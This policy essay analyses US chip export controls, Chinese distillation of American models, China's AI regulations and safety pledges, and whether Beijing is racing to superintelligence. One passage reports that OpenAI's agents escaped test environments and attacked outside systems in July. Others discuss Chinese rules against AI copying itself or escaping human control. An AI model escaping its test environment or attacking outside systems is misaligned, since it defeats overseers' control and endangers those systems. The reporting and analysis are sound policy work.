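The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that TSMC, in Taiwan, had made more than two million processor parts that ended up with Huawei after other companies ordered them without revealing the real customer. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 therefore overstates what SMIC could have produced alone. The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded to such orders in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which makes manufacturers check who is behind an order.

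Smuggling may have given China nearly as much computing power as Huawei did. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A Huawei 910C has about four-fifths of the processing performance of an H100, so the 200,000 chips in Kessler's estimate would equal about 160,000 H100s. If most of the smuggled chips were H100s or similar, the middle estimate comes close to a year of Huawei's production. But the range is so wide that smuggling could have been either trivial or China's main source of advanced chips.

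Chinese developers have said openly that the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower than that of the best closed models because it had been trained with less compute. Justin Lin, then a technical leader at Alibaba, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of compute to research while his team used most of its own to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent at most. Such statements could be partly excuses, but the companies also have a reason to play down the shortage, since investors and customers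 dislike it.

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023. Because the links between these chips were slower, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data instead of doing calculations. Many commentators took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed, but it shows that the company could work around a weak restriction, not that it could succeed without advanced chips. When DeepSeek tried to train its next major model on Huawei chips in 2025, technical problems delayed the model and the company went back to Nvidia chips for training, according to the Financial Times.

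ChinaTalk's assumptions about American compute allow a rough estimate of how far the chip shortage sets China back. If a leading company's compute normally quadruples every year and progress depends on compute alone, a country with one fifth as much compute (15 per cent against 75) is log(5)/log(4) = 1.16 years behind, or about 14 months. The measured lag is six to nine months. Better methods, distillation, and smuggled or rented chips could explain the difference. ChinaTalk estimated that the lag would be 13 to 14 months without American work to follow, but that estimate also relies on compute trends, so it does not independently support the 14-month figure.

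### What Beijing did in response

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022. It announced a national chip investment fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in May 2024. The second was 47 per cent larger than the first, and the third was 69 per cent larger than the second. If the third had grown by 47 per cent again, it would have been about 300 billion yuan, so on this crude comparison the controls account for at most 44 billion yuan of it. But the United States had already restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei by 2019, so the second fund was also partly a response to American pressure.

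Spending by private companies may have changed more than these funds have. Before the controls, a company like Tencent had little reason to use an inferior Chinese chip. Each new rule makes American supply less certain, so Huawei gains customers that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

Beijing also pushed companies away from Nvidia after Washington loosened the rules. In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security weaknesses in the chip. Over the next two months officials urged companies to avoid the H20 and told them to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, may have made these measures easier to justify when he said in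 July that the aim of selling chips to China was to get its developers "addicted" to American technology.

China also responded by restricting mineral exports. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its controls on memory and chipmaking, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, but that was a response to Trump's tariffs.

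The clearest exchange began in late September 2025, when the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. On 9 October China announced far wider rare-earth controls, which could have disrupted chip production around the world. A month later both countries suspended their new rules for a year, in the American case until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The truce also covered tariffs and other matters, so the rare-earth controls were not the only reason Washington retreated. Still, China had shown that it could harm the US economy in response to export controls.

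China's reaction to the November 2026 rule was milder. Its foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. There Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026). Chip disputes remained unresolved, though the wider trade truce continued until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

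### Whether China offered to limit its AI

In four years of controls, China has not publicly offered to limit the development of its AI models in return for chips. It has restricted metal exports, supported domestic manufacturers and complained, and its diplomats raised the controls when the two countries discussed AI risks in Geneva in 2024. China and the United States agreed that year to keep AI out of nuclear decisions, but this was not part of a bargain over chips. In Shenzhen, Xi expressed a shared concern but did not propose a limit.

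The United States has not publicly asked for one either. It has demanded a share of Nvidia's revenue and has used export restrictions in bargaining over rare earths. The H200 rule already makes licences depend on testing and on information about who will use the chips. The government could also require buyers to let outsiders test their most powerful models, or to report their largest training runs, but it has not.

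China's failure to hold back under these controls is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a bargain. The controls showed that China could keep developing AI with fewer chips, but not what it would give up to get more.

Some supporters of the controls do not want such a test. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's best AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." If the US kept to that position, China could not obtain those chips by holding back.

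### Two readings of the record

Supporters argue that the controls preserve the American lead, giving the United States time for safety work. They also argue that the controls give it something to offer in negotiations, since China has little reason to make concessions for chips it can buy freely. The statements by DeepSeek and Alibaba support the first argument. The two governments' agreement to suspend rules in exchange in 2025 supports the second, as it shows that both were willing to trade restrictions once each had some to give up.

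Critics argue that the controls strengthen China's chip industry by guaranteeing it customers. Once Chinese chipmakers can supply the whole country, they say, the United States will no longer have leverage from withholding chips or offering them. They also argue that the controls make any talk of safety look like another way to keep China behind, which is how Chinese commentators described Amodei's September proposal. The third chip fund and Beijing's orders to its data centres fit the critics' argument, though Xi was still willing to discuss AI risks three days after the November rule.

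Export controls could hold China back at first and strengthen it later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would have a steady 50 per cent as much compute as the United States without controls. With them, it starts at 15 per cent, but its effort to build its own chips raises that figure by a quarter every year. China would then be worse off for about five years and better off afterwards, since 15 × 1.25^5.4 is about 50. Someone who expects the most dangerous stage of AI development within three years therefore has reason to favour the controls, but if they expect it in ten years, they have reason to worry that the controls are building up China's chip industry.

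The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody knows how China would have done without them. Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, but without the controls the lag might have been three months or the same seven. It is also unclear when the controls began to affect Chinese models. The first rule left the H800 on sale for a year, companies stockpiled chips before each change, and models take months to train. The full effect would therefore have appeared in 2024 at the earliest, when it would have been hard to separate from the effect of the more efficient methods that DeepSeek and others were finding.

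Changes in the rules provide better evidence. If the November 2026 rule works as intended, Chinese companies that depended on rented chips abroad should fall further behind during 2027 than those with large supplies at home. If the gap between the two groups does not change, either the companies have found a way around the rule or chips matter less than its drafters think. The critics need to show that Chinese output grew faster in the kinds of chips and machines that Washington restricted than in similar ones it left alone. A rise in total output would not be enough, because China was already spending heavily on all of them.

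When Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, Chinese officials told companies to buy less. That is hard to explain if American denial was the only reason for China's self-sufficiency drive. Officials may have wanted independence from American chips in any case, or three years of controls may have convinced them that Washington could cut off supplies again at any time. Chinese planning documents from before 2022, such as the industrial strategy Made in China 2025, support the first explanation. Washington's quick reversal of its H20 ban makes the second plausible.

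The effect of the controls on China's willingness to accept limits is easier to test than their effect on its chip industry. The United States could offer to license a fixed number of H200s to Chinese companies that accept outside testing of their most capable models, and withdraw the licences if they stop. Beijing would have to value the chips more than protecting its own manufacturers, which is uncertain after its treatment of the H20 and H200. If China could expect the next American administration to honour the offer, a refusal would be far better evidence than any so far that China will not hold back.

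## Copying the leader: distillation and open models

Washington designed the chip controls to slow China down. An American slowdown could do the same if Chinese developers get much of their progress from American models and research. The more they depend on copying, the weaker the objection that China would carry on at full speed if the United States slowed down. American officials usually accuse China of copying for a different reason, which is to show how hard it is competing.

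### How distillation works

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. A stronger model can also grade a weaker one's answers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example of distillation from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from Alibaba.

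DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 gives an idea of how much distillation helps. DeepSeek trained one copy of a mid-sized Alibaba model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and another on answers written by R1. The first scored 47 per cent on a mathematics competition and the second 73 per cent. But going beyond the best existing models may still require a stronger starting model and more training by trial and error, according to the paper. The White House has also conceded, in a memorandum quoted by Asia Times, that distilled copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

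American companies can close the accounts of suspected copiers, but this only partly works. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese developers go through resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Each request may look innocent on its own, so companies have to look for suspicious patterns across thousands of them.

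Companies can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists measures that American agencies recommend, such as showing less of a model's reasoning or switching suspected copiers to a weaker model. But if a company switches a customer by mistake, that customer gets a weaker model than the one they paid for.

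### The allegations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" (Michigan Public, 2026). Neither published the evidence. DeepSeek responded in a Nature paper that September, saying it had not deliberately added AI-written text when building the model underlying R1, though some web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

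Anthropic published more detail in February 2026. It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best-known of the three, for 150,000, or less than 1 per cent. Anthropic says that technical data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The claims are specific, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has not published the records behind them.

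In April a White House memorandum by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets. Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

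The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most sweeping accusation on 8 September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

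The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor guide. A few billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. But a small set of good answers can teach a valuable skill, and the Shanghai researchers needed only about 10,000 examples. Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

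China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also accused American companies of extensively distilling Chinese models, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*. In these statements, the ministry defends distillation in general but does not say whether the six companies used fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has made a more specific denial, attributing the gains in Kimi K3 to changes in the model's design.

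### A narrow demand on China

The United States asked China to restrain its developers in this dispute. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' output could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation but said it was open to acting against actual theft. The Chinese side made no concrete commitment. On 23 July Bessent publicly threatened sanctions.

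Washington was asking for much less than a limit on training, and American companies could partly check compliance by watching their own traffic. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports a bill that would allow but not require sanctions on companies that copy models, so the president could withhold them if the copying stopped. Chinese developers have since asked their industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, according to one of Reuters' sources. This suggests American pressure has made them more cautious, but it doesn't show that they have stopped copying.

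### Theft, publication and open weights

A follower that stole a model's parameters would gain more than by distilling it, because it would have the complete system and could develop it further. One successful theft could erase most of a lead at once. In June 2026 Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. However, the distillation allegations do not include stolen parameters. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China, but those secrets concerned chips and data-centre software.

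Much of what Chinese developers learn is public anyway. The American researcher Keller Jordan published a training method, Muon, in 2024. In 2025 Moonshot adapted it to train a much larger model, Kimi K2, and published the improved version, which American developers can now use. The security agencies' list of Moonshot's sources includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Closing accounts cannot stop anyone from distilling an open model.

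Open weights also spread any abilities a Chinese company has copied. Just Security cites an analysis which found that other Chinese developers pick up these abilities from open models and published designs, so sanctions on a few companies would not stop the spread. American companies also build products on Chinese open models. If China took the lead and kept publishing, the United States would benefit from following, but a Chinese government that thought the lead was decisive might tell its companies to stop publishing.

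### How much delay the follower's dependence adds

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace questioned the assumption that AI developers are in an arms race that anyone who slows down must lose. China's position as a follower is one reason to doubt that assumption. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for others' breakthroughs.

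Suppose that a share d of the follower's speed comes from the leader's progress. Any cut in the leader's speed then cuts the follower's speed by d times as much. As with an agreed Chinese slowdown, a lead of L months allows a total delay of

L/(1 − d).

With a lead of six months and d = 0.5, the delay is 12 months instead of six. With d = 0.25 the delay is eight months, and with d = 0.75 it is 24.

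Nobody knows the value of d. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Just Security, which favours a tough response, accepts that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one company. ChinaTalk estimates that following the leader saves China about seven months, but this does not settle the value of d, which is a share of speed.

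The formula also treats d as fixed, although a follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Suppose instead that its gain from copying is proportional to the gap. At six months behind, copying provides half its speed, at three months behind it adds half as much, and at no gap it adds nothing. The follower's own research alone would carry it at half the leader's normal speed. The results then depend on how sharply the leader slows:

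| Leader's speed | Delay if d stays at 0.5 | Delay if copying helps less as the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 12 months | 8 months |
| 25% of normal | 12 months | 10 months |
| 75% of normal | 12 months | No limit, with a lead of 3 months |

In the last case, the follower closes in until copying adds only a quarter of the leader's normal speed to its own. Both then move at the same pace, with the follower three months behind. The leader could therefore keep up a mild slowdown indefinitely, but a full stop would gain less than the simple formula suggests.

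But a follower can respond by doing more of its own research. If China raised its independent speed from 50 to 80 per cent of the American norm, it would take about 29 months to catch up with a leader running at 75 per cent. The United States would have gained only seven months of delay.

### Original Chinese work

Chinese developers' published work shows that they can do more than copy, so China would not necessarily stop if the United States stopped. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it had trained a model called R1-Zero to reason by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it worked examples. OpenAI had kept its own method secret. Later that year, DeepSeek introduced a way to process long texts with less computation by having the model consult only selected parts of them. In November 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company claims performs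 as well as models about three to four times its size.

Most of these advances make known abilities cheaper. OpenAI had released o1 four months before R1, so DeepSeek already knew that such reasoning was possible. Even perfect protection against distillation would not hide that an ability is possible once the leader sells it to the public. The record suggests that China would keep advancing without American models to follow, but more slowly, especially in finding new abilities.

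The autumn of 2026 provided a partial test, as American companies got better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who told Reuters that Z.AI missed its November date for a larger model, GLM-5.5, partly because of these safeguards. The same person said new limits on rented chips could delay the model until 2027, so the two causes are hard to separate. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says that blocking distillation mainly hurts the refinement of existing models, while a lack of compute hurts the long first stage of training, which builds a new model's basic abilities.

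### The suspension of June 2026

The United States briefly cut off foreign access to two of its strongest models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. The Greenberg Traurig law firm's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

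The order would have hindered distillation, but no public evidence shows that this was its purpose. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details and that the company understood the concern to be a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions unconfirmed reports that officials feared a China-linked group would exploit the flaw to reach Mythos. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report malicious activity. Fable returned the next day.

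The security agencies later claimed that Moonshot had used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had launched Fable only days before the suspension, and K3 was already in the rankings in July. If the claim is correct, Moonshot gathered the data within a few weeks, even though Fable was offline for most of that time, and could have used it only late in K3's training. A short suspension would therefore be a weak barrier to distillation.

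A lasting cutoff would deprive American companies of foreign customers and allies of access to American models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models. The critic Gary Marcus warned that the order could drive Chinese-born researchers back to China, where they would strengthen its independent research.

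A successful cut-off would also end the dependence that makes China slow down when the United States does. China would have nothing left to copy, so d would be zero. ChinaTalk estimates that China would then lag by 13 to 14 months, and the United States could delay by that long. With today's lead of about six months and d = 0.5, it could delay by 12 months without a cut-off. Supporters of a slowdown therefore cannot count both a wider lead and China's dependence as benefits, because the cut-off would widen the lead by ending the dependence.

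## China's own limits on AI, and what it is aiming for

Without American models to follow, China's pace would depend on its chips, its researchers, and what its government allows and wants. Beijing already restricts AI in ways that no foreign government has asked for. Most of its rules govern what the public can see and use, and few apply to the research that produces stronger models.

### Rules for public services

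The Chinese central government's main rule on chatbots and image generators is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with regulators. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites subversion or undermines national unity, as well as discrimination, violence and obscenity. They must also explain their training data to inspectors, and regulators can suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation.

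Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally, for example to speed up its own research, without registering it. The rule does not cover recursive self-improvement inside a company, which is the development that most worries Amodei.

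Developers had registered 302 AI systems by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says registration resembles a licensing regime that tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A national standard from April 2025 sets out the tests and covers 31 categories of risk, with thresholds that took effect that November. At least 96 per cent of a model's training data must count as safe, and before release the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of prompts meant to provoke forbidden answers, according to 24.KG, a Kyrgyz news agency summarising Wall Street Journal reporting. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped write these requirements. A model could meet them and still be very good at hacking into computers.

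Since 1 September 2025, AI-generated content has also had to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a Chinese-language review of the year's rules, describes active enforcement, with platforms working under Shanghai's internet regulator removing more than 820,000 items and taking more than 2,700 AI agents offline by June 2025.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the newest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality to form a lasting emotional bond. Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and must remind users who seem addicted how long they have been talking. They must assess safety before launch and again when a service reaches one million registered users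 or 100,000 monthly users. Work assistants and scientific research are exempt. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a small sum for a large company, but regulators can also order a provider to close the service.

Beijing adopted these rules for its own reasons, mainly political control and public order, and gave up little by doing so. The rules slow releases and add to companies' expenses, but they don't make the country's best models less capable. Foreigners can check some of the rules' effects, because the regulator publishes lists of registered services and anyone with an account can see what a chatbot refuses to answer.

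### Rules that reach further

China also regulates some AI research. In March 2026 Chinese regulators issued rules for AI work that may pose ethical risks. Organisations doing such work must set up ethics committees, and certain projects need a second review by experts. The August 2025 draft, which Mondaq describes, listed research and development on highly autonomous decision systems among those projects. Reviewers consider issues such as bias, robustness and record-keeping. They could delay a project, but the rules do not limit how capable a model may be.

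China's May 2026 policy on AI agents addresses dangers closer to those that American researchers discuss. It lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and directs developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters explainer in The Tribune. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

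Then, on 16 October, the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on China's own AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the parameters or private know-how of any model that meets one of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
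- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the first threshold. If that figure quadrupled every year, a Chinese model would pass the threshold in about 14 months, but a chip shortage could slow growth. Four Chinese models had already passed the second threshold.

China's draft export controls would ban some exports outright, including systems that are highly successful at attacking computers, escaping test environments or copying themselves, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The commerce ministry said the controls would help keep AI under human control, The Straits Times reports in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But the draft restricts only exports, so it would still let a company build a model that copies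 itself if the company kept the model in China. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for some open-source exports.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before the draft became law. Alibaba also withheld the parameters of its latest flagship, although free downloads had helped make its Qwen models popular around the world. These changes are the clearest case so far of Chinese developers holding back a dangerous capability, and they followed signals from the developers' own government. However, the reductions were in released models, and the companies may have stronger versions internally. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep parameters private, because users then have to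 pay it for access.

### Frameworks and pledges

Official guidance goes further than the binding rules in naming catastrophic risks. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. Both discuss weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) note that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But they conclude that current regulation still deals mainly with content and ordinary security.

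In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, have testers attack them throughout their life cycle, and fix the weaknesses they found. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the text closely follows the commitments that mostly Western companies had signed in Seoul that May. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

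The China AI Safety and Development Association convened the meeting that produced the update. Chinese institutes launched the association in February 2025 as a counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. It links existing organisations and represents them abroad, but has no power to regulate companies. AI Frontiers discusses whether it reflects a serious national commitment or is mostly talk.

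The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, comes closer than any other Chinese safety text to limiting AI development itself. Under the framework, developers would predict a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards. They would compare the results with two kinds of limit. A model nearing a "yellow line" would need stronger safeguards and closer oversight before work continued. Crossing a "red line", such as making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, could lead to restrictions on release or further development. The framework is voluntary, and the two organisations offer it as a model for other developers.

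There is little evidence on whether companies keep their promises. Three Chinese companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, which include publishing a safety framework, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had published one. For the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded seven developers on 33 indicators. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) failed. The institute cautioned that its indicators reward self-regulation and disclosure, which are less common among Chinese companies, and that China already regulates AI by law. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking but did not publish the results. Such tests may make its models safer, but they cannot reassure foreign governments that haven't seen the results.

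State-linked researchers have published some tests of their own. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute reported on 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists contributors from the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. It recommends setting capability thresholds in advance, keeping the option to shut a system down, and coordinating verification so that others can check safety commitments. It does not cover military AI, and it does not represent the views of any company or country.

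### Which international texts China has signed

China has signed several international statements on AI since 2023 and refused others. The table compares its choices with those of the United States.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action on military AI, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American-led declaration on military AI, 2023 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
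| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Declined | Endorsed |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Signed | Declined |
| Declaration on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

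At Bletchley, China, the United States and 26 other countries acknowledged that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. None of the texts in the table is binding or limits the training of frontier models, so signing them committed China to very little. Its refusals are somewhat more informative, because they show that China became warier when a text dealt with military uses. By 2026 the United States was refusing too.

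Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that first signed the Seoul company commitments in May 2024. The organisers approached Chinese companies only in the lead-up to the summit, once they realised how important those companies were, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The absence of other Chinese companies therefore does not necessarily show a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

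China's own Global AI Governance Action Plan, from July 2025, proposes risk testing, sharing information about threats, and emergency response, as well as open-source AI, data centres and help for developing countries. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same time. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement's stated aims are AI that is beneficial, safe and fair.

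China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls the organisation a push to shape the governance of technology outside the United Nations. This is in tension with Beijing's official position, reported in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, that the UN should have the central role. At the launch, Xi promised training places for developing countries. The new body may win China friends and customers, but it cannot limit frontier AI development without the United States and its main developers.

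### Is China racing to superintelligence?

A government racing to build superintelligence would probably concentrate its scarce chips and best researchers on one project, spend heavily and stop its scientists from publishing. China has so far done little of this in public.

China's main national AI plan, "AI Plus", aims to spread the use of AI. The State Council, the country's cabinet, published it in August 2025 and wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. David Cowhig (2026), a translator of Chinese policy texts, describes it as an umbrella strategy with no single funding programme. The science part includes automated research and engineering, so the plan could also speed up AI development.

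State funding also looks modest if only the national AI investment fund is counted. The fund, set up in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), less than 3 per cent of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. This comparison makes the case for Chinese restraint look stronger than it is, because it leaves out local governments, cheap loans, state-owned companies and a broader technology fund that aims to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years.

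The companies are more ambitious than the plan. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and self-improving superintelligence the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than six times the size of the national fund. In September 2026 it announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters. These businesses need to attract investors and recruits, and American companies describe their aims in the same language. If a Chinese company succeeded, though, Beijing would have a superintelligence even if it had not planned to build one.

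China would want its own chips for its factories and armed forces even if it were not racing to build AI. Its spending on chips therefore does not by itself show that the state is racing, though some people cite it as evidence and the money would help in a race. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told AP that both countries want to make sure the other cannot establish a "tech chokepoint" over them (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*).

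On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his essay, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI that both sides of this argument can quote. In Cowhig's translation, Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and wants China to use its ability to mobilise the whole nation. In the same passage he asks for an emphasis on applications and treats security as a baseline requirement. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the dangers he lists include political rumours, cyberattacks, foreign spying and changes in warfare, but not a race to superintelligence. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) says he sees the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty and foreign threats.

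Chen also asked for laws covering AI research and development, which could close the gap in Article 2. He may have wanted them because he worried about uncontrolled AI, or because he wanted to direct research towards national goals. In April he had described military AI as a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

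The Chinese government could still hide a single large training run. A run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. That is roughly a fifth of the middle estimate for the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024. Competing in a race would take far more chips, because developers also need them for experiments and for the next, larger model. Diverting that many from companies already short of chips would be hard to conceal.

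The public evidence therefore better fits a country seeking independence, markets and military strength than one running a crash programme to build superintelligence. This could change quickly, and the signs would include the state taking chips from several companies for one project, or leading researchers ceasing to publish. Alibaba's decision to withhold model parameters looks a little like the second sign, though concern about cyberattacks explains it at least as well.

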